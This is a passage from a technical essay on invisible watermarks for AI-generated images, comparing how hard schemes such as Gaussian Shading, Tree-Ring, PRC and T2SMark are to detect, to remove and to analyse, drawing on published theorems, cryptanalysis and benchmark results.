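If the tester makes the lighthouse picture twice from the same prompt, once from ordinary noise and once from marked noise, the two pictures will show different lighthouses. The tester could keep the sizes of the random numbers and change only the signs that Gaussian Shading requires, but that would still flip about half of the signs and change the picture.

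Subtracting an unmarked image from one with a seed-based watermark would mostly show differences in the scene, such as a lighthouse in a different position. Changed-pixel counts and PSNR, which are useful for post-hoc marks, therefore don't measure how well a seed-based mark is hidden.

Payload per pixel also stops being a useful measure. Gaussian Shading's 256 bits come to about 0.001 bits per pixel, which would be a tiny payload in steganography. But Gaussian Shading sets all 16,384 signs whether the message has one bit or 256. Tree-Ring has no payload, yet a neural network can detect it easily.

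The high-pass filters that steganalysers use to suppress image content may also be unsuitable here. Gunn and colleagues generated several images of a rose breaking through ice with the same Gaussian Shading key, and the flower appeared in the same place every time. A steganalyser that filtered out the content could miss this repeated placement.

The theory behind the detection error still applies, because the total variation distance compares two distributions and doesn't need paired images. $P$ is now the distribution of pictures that the generator makes from ordinary noise, and $Q$ is the distribution it makes from marked noise. The tester can't use photographs as samples from $P$, since a detector could then succeed by recognising AI images, as probably happened with one of the substitute detectors in WAVES. The marked and unmarked pictures should come from the same model, settings and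 range of prompts. The tester should keep all the pictures from one prompt in the same set, as steganalysts do with a cover and its stego version.

In one respect the tester is better off than a steganalyst. Nobody knows the distribution of natural photographs, but the distribution of ordinary starting noise is known exactly. The generator then treats marked and unmarked noise in the same way, and running two distributions through the same process can't make them easier to tell apart:

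$$TV(\text{marked images},\ \text{unmarked images}) \ \le\ TV(\text{marked noise},\ \text{ordinary noise})$$

A calculation about the noise therefore sets a limit on every possible steganalyser.

### Gaussian Shading with one key and with many

Suppose the company uses the same key, message and keystream for every picture. The sign of each noise coordinate is then always the same. Take a coordinate whose sign is always positive. Ordinary noise has the bell-curve density $\varphi(z)$, while marked noise has the density $2\varphi(z)$ above zero and none below. The total variation distance is half the area between the two curves:

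$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\int_{-\infty}^{0}\varphi(z)\,dz + \int_{0}^{\infty}\varphi(z)\,dz\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $L$ coordinates, marked noise always has the one fixed pattern of signs, and ordinary noise has that pattern with probability $2^{-L}$. The best test is simply to check for the pattern, so

$$TV = 1 - 2^{-L} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_E^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - TV\right) = 2^{-(L+1)}$$

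| Coordinates | Total variation distance | Lowest possible detection error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.05% |
| 16,384 | 1, to more than 4,900 decimal places | practically zero |

These figures apply to an observer who sees the noise itself and knows the sign pattern. An observer who has only the images must estimate the noise by inversion, which still recovers more than 80% of the signs, compared with 50% by chance. A collection of watermarked images also reveals the pattern, because noise samples that share a key, message and keystream have identical signs, while ordinary samples agree in only about half.

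The watermark does even worse on Cachin's relative entropy, which is infinite for a single coordinate because half of the values that ordinary noise can take are impossible in marked noise. Gesny and Giboulot get the same infinite value for their own scheme and avoid it with an approximation that holds when there are many coordinates.

Now suppose the company picks a new random key for every picture. Each coordinate is then equally likely to be restricted to the positive or the negative half, and for any $z$ the average density is

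$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\varphi(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \varphi(z)$$

For $L$ coordinates, each of the $2^L$ sign patterns occurs with probability $2^{-L}$ and has $2^L$ times the density of ordinary noise, so the average is again exactly ordinary noise. The total variation distance falls from almost 1 to 0, although each image still carries the same kind of mark. This is an extreme case of the effect that misled the steganalysts who reused a key.

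The same reasoning works for Tree-Ring. The table gives the distance between marked and ordinary noise.

| Scheme | One key for all pictures | A new random key for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring, zeros | 1 | 1 |
| Tree-Ring, rings | 1 | 1 |
| Tree-Ring, random values | 1 | 0 |
| Gaussian Shading, fixed message | $1 - 2^{-16384}$ | 0 |

New keys don't help the versions with exact zeros or constant rings, because ordinary noise almost never contains either. The version with random values averages out across keys if the company draws those values as it would draw ordinary noise. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), a later scheme, uses this version of Tree-Ring in its comparisons for much the same reason. With one key, even simple averages can reveal Tree-Ring's mark. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) describes an attack that estimates the mark by subtracting the average unmarked image from the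 average marked one.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues call Gaussian Shading "performance-lossless" and offer a proof. They argue that a program that could tell marked pictures from unmarked ones could also tell ChaCha20's output from truly random bits, which cryptographers believe no practical program can do. Gunn and colleagues object that the proof covers only a single picture, not a set made with the same key. They also found from the published code that the original quality test seemed to use a new key for every picture.

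When Gunn and colleagues kept the key fixed, the pictures changed measurably. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two collections of images are more alike. On one set of prompts, it rose from 63.5 for unmarked pictures to 69.9 for Gaussian Shading. Yang, Fang and colleagues found that pictures made from the same prompt differed less from one another, with their measure of the difference falling from 0.707 to 0.645.

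The company could avoid all this by giving each picture a new nonce, a number that the cipher uses with the key to generate the keystream. But the detector needs the same nonce to decrypt the signs. Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena (2024), in *CLUE-MARK*, consider changing the nonce impractical because the detector has no record of which one each picture used. Gesny and Giboulot rule out using many keys for a similar reason. They assume that the company has one permanent key and gives each user a different message, so each user has a single sign pattern.

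Changing only the message isn't enough. The cipher flips a fixed set of bits, so the 64 copies of each message bit always keep the same relation to one another, even though each sign looks random on its own.

### What cryptographers mean by undetectable

Even with a new key for every picture, a real cipher can't quite achieve the zero in the table. A ChaCha20 key has 256 bits, so for a given message and nonce the cipher can produce at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{16384}$ possible sign patterns. A warden with unlimited time could try every key and check whether one produces the picture's sign pattern. Cryptographers therefore ask only that nobody can detect the mark with a feasible amount of computing.

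Shehata and colleagues and Gunn and colleagues use nearly the same definition. The warden, here a program $D$, faces a generator that either marks every picture with one fixed secret key $k$ or marks none. $D$ may request as many pictures as it has time for, with any prompts it likes, and then has to say which generator it has. Its advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(D) = \left|\Pr\left[D \text{ answers "marked"} \mid \text{marked with } k\right] - \Pr\left[D \text{ answers "marked"} \mid \text{unmarked}\right]\right|$$

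The watermark is undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every efficient program. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the scheme's size, and the advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by every fixed power of that size.

If the two generators are equally likely, a warden with advantage $\mathrm{Adv}$ has an average error of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{Adv})$, so undetectability means that even the best efficient warden has an error close to 50%. This is a much stricter requirement than a good score on a steganalysis benchmark, because it covers every efficient warden, including those nobody has thought of, and lets them compare as many images as they like. The key also stays fixed throughout, as a watermarking company would want.

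### How a pseudorandom code hides a pattern

The watermark by Gunn and colleagues, usually called PRC, also uses the signs of the noise, but with a new sign pattern for every picture under the same key. It relies on a pseudorandom code, a kind of error-correcting code that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024. The bit strings this code produces look random to anyone without the key, even someone who has many of them.

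The secret is a long list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions in the string, three in most of the experiments, such as positions 7, 90 and 4,012. In a perfect codeword, the bits in those positions contain an even number of ones, once the reader has removed a fixed mask that is part of the key. The program picks a random string that satisfies the checks, flips a small share of its bits at random, and uses the result as the signs:

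$$z_i = c_i\,|y_i|$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 or −1, depending on the codeword, and $y_i$ is ordinary noise. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell such strings from random ones if the checks are long enough. The proof depends on no such method existing, just as the security of other cryptography depends on problems that seem hard.

The detector recovers the noise, reads its signs and counts how many checks hold. In a random string, about half do. If each bit is wrong with probability $e$, a check on $t$ positions holds whenever the number of errors among them is even, which happens with probability

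$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1-2e)^t\right)$$

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found that about 7.4% of the bits were wrong when the detector read them from a picture, including those the program had flipped on purpose. At that error rate, about 81% of the checks would hold if each used three positions. With more than 15,000 checks, this is almost impossible to mistake for the 50% expected by chance. With seven positions per check, the share falls to 66%. Longer checks hide the pattern better, but the watermark then tolerates less damage to the picture.

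Gunn and colleagues mostly used three positions per check, which is too few for their proof of undetectability to apply. They describe a search through the possible checks that takes roughly $n^{t-1}$ steps for $n$ coordinates and $t$ positions per check. With 16,384 coordinates and three positions, that is $2^{28}$, or about 270 million steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. With seven positions, which they recommend for real undetectability, it is $2^{84}$. They also warn that their scheme in its current form is unsuitable for steganography.

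*Gaussian Shading++* uses a pseudorandom code to embed a 32-bit seed in the image, so the detector can recover the randomness it needs without a record of each image. CLUE-Mark, by Shehata and colleagues, changes the noise along only one secret direction, where the values cluster at regular intervals. Finding that direction should be as hard as solving a well-studied lattice problem, although the proof needs a stricter version of the usual assumption. Shehata and colleagues put undetectability first and aim only for the mark to survive ordinary handling, such as JPEG compression.

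### Two tests with ResNet-18

Gunn and colleagues also tested whether the watermarks could be detected in practice, much as steganalysts do. For each watermark, they trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network for recognising objects, on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. The network learned to classify new pictures perfectly for every watermark they tested except PRC. With PRC, it gradually memorised the training pictures but was right only 50% of the time on new ones.

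They then chose the key for each picture at random from a set of two or ten. Even with ten keys, the network soon learned to detect every watermark except PRC, so a company can't rely on rotating a few keys to hide a watermark. In another test, which requires no unmarked pictures, the network had to tell pictures marked with one key from pictures marked with another, and it again failed only on PRC.

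The second group to run such a test, Yang, Fang and colleagues, had their own rival watermark, T2SMark. It puts message bits only in the coordinates where the noise is at least 0.674 away from zero, about half of them, because inversion often gets the sign of smaller values wrong. For each picture, it also picks a random 16-bit session key, hides that key in one part of the noise using the company's master key, and uses the session key to encrypt the message in the rest. The signs therefore vary from picture to picture, but the detector needs only the master key.

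For each watermark, they fixed the key and message and trained ResNet-18 on 8,000 marked and 8,000 clean images. They tested it on 500 of each, then repeated the experiment with a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table shows the network's accuracy.

| Watermark | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.4% | 99.1% |
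| PRC | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| T2SMark | 57.8% | 51.8% |

The results for Gaussian Shading agree with the fixed-key calculation. The network had no access to the noise or the key, but it could still learn what the pictures had in common.

The 53.2% is only weak evidence that PRC isn't entirely immune to detection, as Yang, Fang and colleagues suggest. Guessing on 1,000 pictures gives an average score of 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so 53.2% is just two standard deviations above chance. T2SMark's 57.8% is nearly five above, so the network had clearly detected something in the marked pictures. Yang, Fang and colleagues think it detected a slight disturbance in the distribution, caused by the way the session key is stored in the larger values. The short session key may also have helped, because it has only 65,536 possible values, so nearly 500 pairs among 8,000 marked pictures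 would share one.

Both groups used ResNet-18, though Gunn and colleagues also tried several other networks on PRC. Neither result rules out a better detector. A network trained on pictures is also unlikely to find parity checks, which leave no trace in any single position or pair of positions.

### The cryptanalysis of PRC

Wang and colleagues looked for the checks directly. In December 2025 they published the first full cryptanalysis of the code behind PRC, and reported that an attacker could detect the watermark with near certainty in about $2^{22}$ operations (some four million), which a laptop can do in moments.

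Wang and colleagues' attacker has more information than the warden in a steganalysis benchmark. Some versions of the code have a public key for writing the mark and a secret key for detecting it, and Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the public key. In the scheme that Gunn and colleagues describe, a single secret key is used for both, and outsiders don't have it. The attack is therefore most relevant to a company that lets partners add its watermark. An attacker who has only images would need something like the slower search that Gunn and colleagues describe.

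Wang and colleagues tried two detection attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with the following results.

| Attack | Positions per check | Keys it worked on | Marked output recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering part of the secret key | 3 | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Recovering part of the secret key | 4 | 78.9% | 66% | 4% |
| Exploiting weak keys | 3 | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Exploiting weak keys | 4 | 2.3% | 100% | 0% |

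The attacks still succeeded when the attacker inverted the pictures with a different model from the company's. A fault in how the program generates keys produces weak ones, and Wang and colleagues propose a procedure that makes weak keys extremely rare.

The other attack is harder to prevent. It would take fewer than $2^{46}$ operations even with seven positions per check, the setting that Gunn and colleagues recommend. Cryptographers usually want at least $2^{128}$. Wang and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take checks of 15 positions and about a million noise coordinates. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 16,384 coordinates at its usual image size, and the largest of the newer generators that Gesny and Giboulot tested has 262,144.

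A steganalysis benchmark that relied on ResNet-18 would have given PRC an almost perfect score for being hard to detect, even when PRC used the three-position checks that Wang and colleagues broke. For a watermark built on cryptography, the tester therefore also needs a cryptanalyst's estimate of how much computation an attacker would need to detect it, given the keys the attacker has.

### Choosing the keys for a test

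For seed-based marks, a tester can still train a new steganalyser on two labelled collections and report its $P_E$ on images held out from training. The meaning of the score depends on the keys, which should be chosen the way the company chooses them in practice.

If the company has one key, the training and test pictures should share it. The tester should repeat the experiment with several other keys, since one sign pattern may affect the pictures more than another. Yang, Fang and colleagues found that the quality of Gaussian Shading's pictures varied noticeably with the key and message. If each user has a fixed message, the tester should keep the message fixed too. PRC needs no special treatment, because it produces a new pattern for each picture under a single key.

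Testing with a new key for every image is appropriate only if the company also uses a new key each time and can still find the right one for an image of unknown origin. With truly random new keys, no steganalyser could do better than guessing against Gaussian Shading, but with one key and one message, ResNet-18 was right 99.4% of the time.

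## Whether a mark that is hard to detect is also hard to remove

The case for treating steganalysis scores as evidence of robustness comes down to a short argument:

1. An attacker has to find a watermark in order to remove it.
2. Steganalysis measures how easily someone without the key can find it.
3. A watermark that does well on a steganalysis benchmark is therefore hard to remove.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but only for deliberate removal. When a website compresses an upload or a newspaper crops a screenshot, nobody is looking for the mark, so being hard to find doesn't protect it.

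### Removing a mark without finding it

A mark that is hard to detect is not always hard to remove, so the first premise is false as a general rule. Regenerating an image with a generative model can erase its watermark, because the model rebuilds the scene without necessarily copying the faint pattern. The attacker doesn't need a key, a detector or any knowledge of which watermark the image carries.

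Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, turned this into a theorem. They call a mark invisible if it moves the image by a distance of at most $\Delta$, where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Someone then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value and cleans up the result with any program. If the company's detector has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the share of marked images it finds can't exceed

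$$\Phi\left(\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. $L$ is 1 if the noise goes directly onto the pixels. If it goes onto a latent instead, $L$ measures how much the image encoder shrinks or magnifies the mark. With $L\Delta/\sigma$ equal to 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, no detector could find more than 1.8% of marked images. With a ratio of 5, the limit is 97%, which is hardly a limit at all.

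The bound applies even to a detector that has the unmarked original, because the cleaning step can't restore information that the noise has destroyed. According to a second theorem, if the program cleans noisy unmarked pictures well, it will usually clean marked ones nearly as well.

The assumptions are more demanding than they look, because $\Delta$ adds up over the whole picture. A mark at a PSNR of 42 dB changes each value by about two grey levels. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so $\Delta$ is nearly 1,800 levels. Bringing the ratio down to 1 in the pixels themselves would take noise of nearly 1,800 levels on every value, on a scale of only 256, which would obliterate the lighthouse. The guarantee is therefore useful only when $L$ is small. Zhao and colleagues expect that any general bound on $L$ for neural encoders would be too loose to use, and they note that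 a designer could choose a mark that the encoder magnifies.

Their experiments are more worrying for watermark designers than the theorem. An attacker who had only the marked pictures removed three of the four watermarks tested from more than 99% of them. The attacker could remove the fourth, StegaStamp, only by accepting a greater loss of quality. StegaStamp had also changed the pictures far more than the others, with a PSNR of 28.5 dB on photographs, compared with 39 to 42 dB. This fits the theorem, since removing a mark with a larger $\Delta$ takes more noise. Being hard to detect can't explain StegaStamp's robustness, because a standard network learned to recognise its images perfectly in the experiments by Gunn and colleagues.

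### The theorem in Watermarks in the Sand

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved a broader result that holds however much the watermark changes the image. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly reducing the image's quality. Under their assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even if the company keeps both its key and its detector secret.

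The attacker has two tools, called oracles because the proof assumes their answers. A quality oracle scores how well a picture answers the prompt. A perturbation oracle changes the picture at random and preserves its quality with at least a fixed probability, $\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$. The attacker keeps the changes that don't lower the score, which produces a random walk among equally good answers to the prompt.

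The proof also assumes that this random walk mixes, meaning that it can reach every good picture and eventually forgets where it started. The final picture then depends on the oracles and on chance, but no longer on the company's key. The detector therefore has no better reason to flag it than to flag any other unmarked picture, which it does at its false-alarm rate, $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$. The theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about

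$$\frac{1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}}}{2}$$

or 45% if the false-alarm rate is 10%. The division by two appears because the basic version assumes mixing only among pictures of at least median quality. If the walk also mixes among worse pictures, the success rate can approach $1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$. The number of changes needed grows with the mixing time and with $1/\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$.

The proof does not depend on how easily outsiders can detect the mark. Where its assumptions hold, an undetectable watermark is as removable as an obvious one, so a perfect steganalysis score does not mean the watermark will resist removal.

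Zhang and colleagues worked mainly on text but also ran a small test on images. After the attack, the average p-value, which is the chance that an unmarked picture would look at least as marked as the one tested, rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature and from 0.00002 to 0.21 for an older frequency-based mark. GPT-4, as judge, slightly preferred the pictures from before the attack. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the model that made the changes was not much weaker than the generators whose marks it removed.

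### Replies to the removal theorems

One response to Zhao and colleagues, which they suggest themselves, is to give up their kind of invisibility and let the marked picture differ greatly from the unmarked one. They tested Tree-Ring, which does this by changing the scene itself. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector still found at least 99.4% of Tree-Ring images after regeneration. But they tested only one strength of each attack. WAVES, which averaged over several strengths and allowed fewer false alarms, reported detection of 61.2%. Changing what the picture shows also doesn't get around the broader theorem, which covers any kind of mark.

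The broader theorem faces a different objection, because the random walk preserves a picture's quality but not necessarily what it shows. That may be enough for a student who needs any decent picture of a lighthouse, but someone who has faked a photograph of a particular politician at a particular meeting needs it to still show that politician at that meeting. Zhang and colleagues accept that "weak" watermarks, which only have to withstand a specified set of changes, can be useful.

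Others doubt that the oracles exist in a usable form. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions on watermarked text. If the random walk mixed, nobody could tell which of two starting texts a heavily edited version came from. In 4,555 tests, language models always identified the right one, even after as many as 1,000 edits. The best automatic judge of quality matched human judgments only 77% of the time. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, and about 10% of the time once human reviewers had rejected the damaged texts.

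These results show that the theorem can be a poor guide to practice, but they don't apply directly to images, because a diffusion model can redraw a patch of grass without making the image noticeably worse, whereas changing a word can ruin a sentence. A comparable test on images would have to check whether the walk's output stops depending on the starting image and whether the automatic judge's assessments match people's.

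Removing a watermark may also leave evidence. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) examined 750 outputs from five removal methods. Only one output had lost its watermark while also staying close to the original and escaping a detector trained to spot tampering.

None of these replies is enough to defend the first premise. They describe factors that might help a mark survive an attacker who hasn't found it, such as a large change to the image or a poor judge of quality, but a steganalyser doesn't measure any of these.

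### What a steganalyser finds

The second premise is closer to the truth, but "find" is ambiguous. A steganalyser decides whether a picture carries a mark, but it need not show which changes would remove the mark. For example, the substitute detectors in WAVES recognised StegaStamp but were almost no help in removing it.

The score also depends on who is trying to detect the mark. Trained networks failed to detect PRC, but cryptanalysts who had its public key succeeded. A good steganalysis score therefore shows only that certain detectors failed, while the argument that a hard-to-detect mark is also hard to remove requires that no attacker could detect it.

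The argument is partly right, because undetectability blocks one attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute detector and then fools it. This attack fails if the substitute can't be trained. Gunn and colleagues found that it removed Tree-Ring's mark with minimal effect on image quality, but they couldn't train the substitute for PRC. An attacker can still try compression, cropping or regeneration.

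### Examples of all four combinations

If being hard to detect guaranteed robustness, or ruled it out, at least one cell of this table would be empty.

| | Usually fails after ordinary changes | Usually survives them |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to detect | a 40-bit message in the last bits of 40 secret pixels | T2SMark |
| Easy to detect | DWTDCT | StegaStamp, or Gaussian Shading with one key |

The 40-bit message, a constructed example, is nearly as faint and fragile as the single altered pixel described earlier. About half of the chosen pixels already have the right last bit, so the embedder changes only about 20 pixels in a large photograph, each by one grey level.

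DWTDCT is both easy to detect and fragile. The network used by Gunn and colleagues learned to recognise it. Yang, Fang and colleagues detected only 17.3% of DWTDCT-marked images after their distortions, at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Their detector missed nearly 8% even before any distortion.

The table shows that neither property implies the other. It can't show how often they occur together, because one example is enough to fill a cell. Most real watermarks might still fall along one diagonal of the table, and a simple model gives a reason to expect this.

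### What happens when the signal gets stronger

Take a greyscale picture of 512 by 512 pixels, so that the number of pixels $N$ is 262,144. Suppose a filter has removed the lighthouse and left Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 grey levels at each pixel. The embedder adds a small amount $a$ to some pixels and subtracts it from others, following a secret pattern $k_i$ of 1s and −1s that changes with every picture:

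$$y_i = n_i + a\,k_i$$

The key holder multiplies each $y_i$ by $k_i$ and adds up the results. In a marked picture, all the contributions from the mark now point the same way. Suppose that editing has added further noise with standard deviation $s$. The gap between the average totals for marked and unmarked pictures, measured in standard deviations, is

$$d_{\text{key}} = \frac{a\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}$$

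and the detection rate is $\Phi\left(d_{\text{key}} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right)$. This has the same form as the bound of Zhao and colleagues, because $a\sqrt N$ is the distance by which the mark moves the picture.

The steganalyser sees the picture before editing but doesn't know the pattern. The additions and subtractions cancel out on average, but they also make the pixels slightly more variable, raising the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2+a^2$. For a faint mark, the best approach is to add up the squares of the $y_i$, which gives approximately

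$$d_{\text{steg}} = \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_E = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{steg}}\right)$$

The table shows the results when editing adds heavy noise, with $s$ equal to 20 grey levels, and the key holder allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Strength $a$, in grey levels | Steganalyser's $P_E$ | Marks found after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 47% | 2% |
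| 0.10 | 33% | 29% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 98% |

A stronger mark is more robust but easier to detect, so a steganalysis benchmark would rank the faintest version of a watermark first and a robustness benchmark would rank it last. Among watermarks that differ mainly in strength, a good steganalysis score therefore suggests poor robustness.

In this model, however, the trade-off between the two properties isn't fixed. Doubling $a$ doubles the key holder's signal and quadruples the steganalyser's, so a designer can gain by spreading a fainter mark over more pixels. In a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, a strength of 0.05 gives the same $P_E$ of 33% as a strength of 0.10 in the smaller picture, but the key holder finds 98% of the marks instead of 29%.

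The calculation treats image noise as independent from pixel to pixel, which real noise isn't. It also leaves out cropping, which does a different kind of damage from noise, and regeneration, which is far more selective. Finally, it assumes a new pattern for every picture, and reusing one would lower $P_E$ without changing robustness.

### PRC as a counterexample

PRC is the strongest evidence against a fixed trade-off, because it is hard to detect without being faint. Like Gaussian Shading, it controls every sign in the starting noise, but its pattern changes with every image. ResNet-18 could barely distinguish its images from unmarked ones.

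Gunn and colleagues also reported that PRC was robust at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the three watermarks that affected image quality least in their tests, PRC was the most robust to every attack. None of the attacks they summarise in the main results brought its detection rate below 99% without markedly reducing image quality. Severe JPEG compression reduced the rate to 94%, but it also blurred the images.

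PRC does have its own trade-off, because a mark whose parity checks cover fewer positions is more robust but easier to detect. If damage left 30% of the recovered signs wrong, about 53.2% of three-position checks would still hold by the earlier formula, compared with 50% in an unmarked picture. With 15,000 checks, chance moves this share by only about 0.4 percentage points, so the mark would still be clear. With seven positions, the share would fall to 50.1% and the mark would be lost. With two, it would rise to 58%. Gunn and colleagues found the two-position version more robust, but fast attacks can detect it.

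A designer who uses PRC therefore still has to trade secrecy against robustness. A longer noise vector can improve this tradeoff because it gives the detector more checks to count, just as a larger picture helped in the additive model.

Theoretical work supports the idea that a watermark can be both hard to detect and hard to remove. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) describes pseudorandom codes as both useful and formally necessary for building robust, undetectable watermarks. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) shows that no binary cryptographic watermark can reliably survive changes to more than half of its encoded bits. This limit is tight, since simple constructions detect tampering at every lower rate of random damage. It applies to the encoded bits, so it doesn't establish how much a person could edit the image before half of them changed.

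PRC is a practical counterexample to the claim that a mark has to be fragile to escape a trained steganalyser, which is the relevant claim for a benchmark. But the version with good robustness uses three-position checks, which cryptanalysts can break, so PRC doesn't yet show that current image generators can combine strong robustness with security against every efficient attacker.

### Four schemes on both scores

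Yang, Fang and colleagues measured the detectability and robustness of four seed-based watermarks. The next table converts ResNet-18's accuracy into an average error, so a higher figure means a mark is harder to detect. Robustness is the share of marked images that the key holder's detector found after distortions such as compression, cropping, blurring and noise, at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. SD stands for Stable Diffusion.

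| Watermark | Steganalyser's error, SD 2.1 | Marks found, SD 2.1 | Steganalyser's error, SD 3.5 Medium | Marks found, SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 2.9% | 90.7% | 1.6% | 31.8% |
| Gaussian Shading | 0.6% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| PRC | 46.8% | 29.4% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| T2SMark | 42.2% | 99.8% | 48.2% | 98.5% |

If the transfer argument is right, robustness should rise with the steganalyser's error. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, however, the correlation between the two is −0.59, and on the newer generator it is −0.04, or practically zero. Leaving PRC out of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 comparison changes the correlation to +0.46, so it can't support a general rule in either direction.

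Four schemes would be too few to show a link between detectability and robustness, even if the two rankings matched perfectly. Of the 24 possible orders, one is a perfect match and one a perfect reversal, so chance alone would produce one or the other one time in twelve. The four schemes are also closely related, since all of them hide the mark in the starting noise and T2SMark builds on the ideas of Gaussian Shading. The distortions didn't include regeneration or any deliberate attack. The comparison also comes from the paper that proposed T2SMark, although it reports that PRC was harder to detect.

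PRC's 29.4% also differs greatly from the results Gunn and colleagues reported. Yang, Fang and colleagues used a far stricter false-alarm rate and different distortions. They also recovered the starting noise with a ten-step inversion, which is faster but less accurate than the 50-step method Gunn and colleagues used. PRC depends heavily on accurate recovery, so the faster method probably hurt its performance more than Gaussian Shading's.

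A company could make PRC more robust by installing a better inversion program, without changing the images it has already released. A steganalyser's score for those images would stay the same, which is a problem for the transfer argument.

### Larger comparisons

Gunn and colleagues scored more schemes on both properties, nine in all, but their network detected every mark except PRC perfectly, so the detection scores vary too little to show much about how they correlate with robustness. StegaStamp and DWTDCT have the same detection score but differ enormously in robustness, so the score can't predict which of the two is harder to remove.

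*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) studied eight schemes, two in-generation and six post-hoc. A classifier trained to identify the watermarking method from the image alone had an overall accuracy of 87.8% to 95.3%. The paper also tested removal by an attacker who knew the method and had publicly available software, but had no key and no access to the detector. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate fell to nearly zero for StegaStamp, Pixel Seal, Video Seal, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, but no single attack of this kind brought it below 50% for RoSteALS or ZoDiac.

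The classifier had to tell the methods apart, which isn't quite the same as telling marked pictures from clean ones, and its overall accuracy doesn't rank the eight methods. But the study shows how much a robustness ranking depends on the attack, since StegaStamp had come first in WAVES.

The best opportunity for a proper test is WARP, a benchmark by Abud and colleagues that covers 32 watermarking schemes and 34 attacks. It measures only robustness and image quality, so a tester would have to add the steganalysis. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 29 independent schemes to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level. WARP has just enough schemes, but several are variants of one another and would count for less.

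The tester would also need more images. WARP's main robustness tests use 1,000 source images from each of two collections, far fewer than Gunn and colleagues used to train a detector for each watermark.

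## Security, or what marked images reveal to someone without the key

A company that watermarks every image it generates also gives outsiders samples of the watermark. An outsider may learn very little from one image, but can collect thousands and look for what they have in common. Steganalysis is more useful for testing security than for testing robustness, because anything a steganalyser learns to recognise is something the marked images reveal.

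### Kalker's definition and Kerckhoffs's principle

In 2001 Ton Kalker defined watermark security as "the inability by unauthorized users to have access to the raw watermarking channel" (quoted in *A Cryptographic Approach for Steganography*, 2017). The channel is where the hidden bits are stored in the image. Under this definition, an outsider who copies a hidden message from one picture into another has broken the watermark's security, even if they can't read the message.

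Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, allows only the key to be secret, so a company can't meet this standard by hiding the rest of its system. Employees leave and software leaks, and a company can change a key far more easily than it can redesign its watermark. According to *Steganography Security* (2018), Teddy Furon and colleagues brought the principle into data hiding in 2002.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out that watermarking doesn't follow the principle by default, because letting outsiders detect a mark gives them information they can use to remove or forge it. Two possible remedies come from cryptography. Asymmetric watermarking lets people detect a mark without being able to write one. A zero-knowledge test would prove that a mark is present without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

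A more basic problem is that many recent neural watermarks have no key. Their only secret is the network or the pattern it writes. Cao and colleagues warn that once such a design becomes known, outsiders can trivially detect, forge or remove the mark.

### Measuring what the images give away

A robustness test does increasing damage to a marked image, while a security test gives an observer an increasing number of undamaged ones. François Cayre, Caroline Fontaine and Teddy Furon formalized security mathematically in 2005, in work that *A chaos-based approach for information hiding security* (2010) traces back to Kalker. They classified attacks by whether the observer has marked images alone, marked images with their messages, marked images with their originals, or many images carrying the same unknown message. They then measured how much uncertainty about the key remained and how precisely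 an observer could estimate it.

A cryptographic key is useless if one bit is wrong, but a close estimate of a watermark's secret pattern may be good enough to write or erase the mark, so the precision of the estimate matters. Bas and Furon's "effective key length" (2013) accounts for inexact keys by measuring how hard it is to find any key that works.

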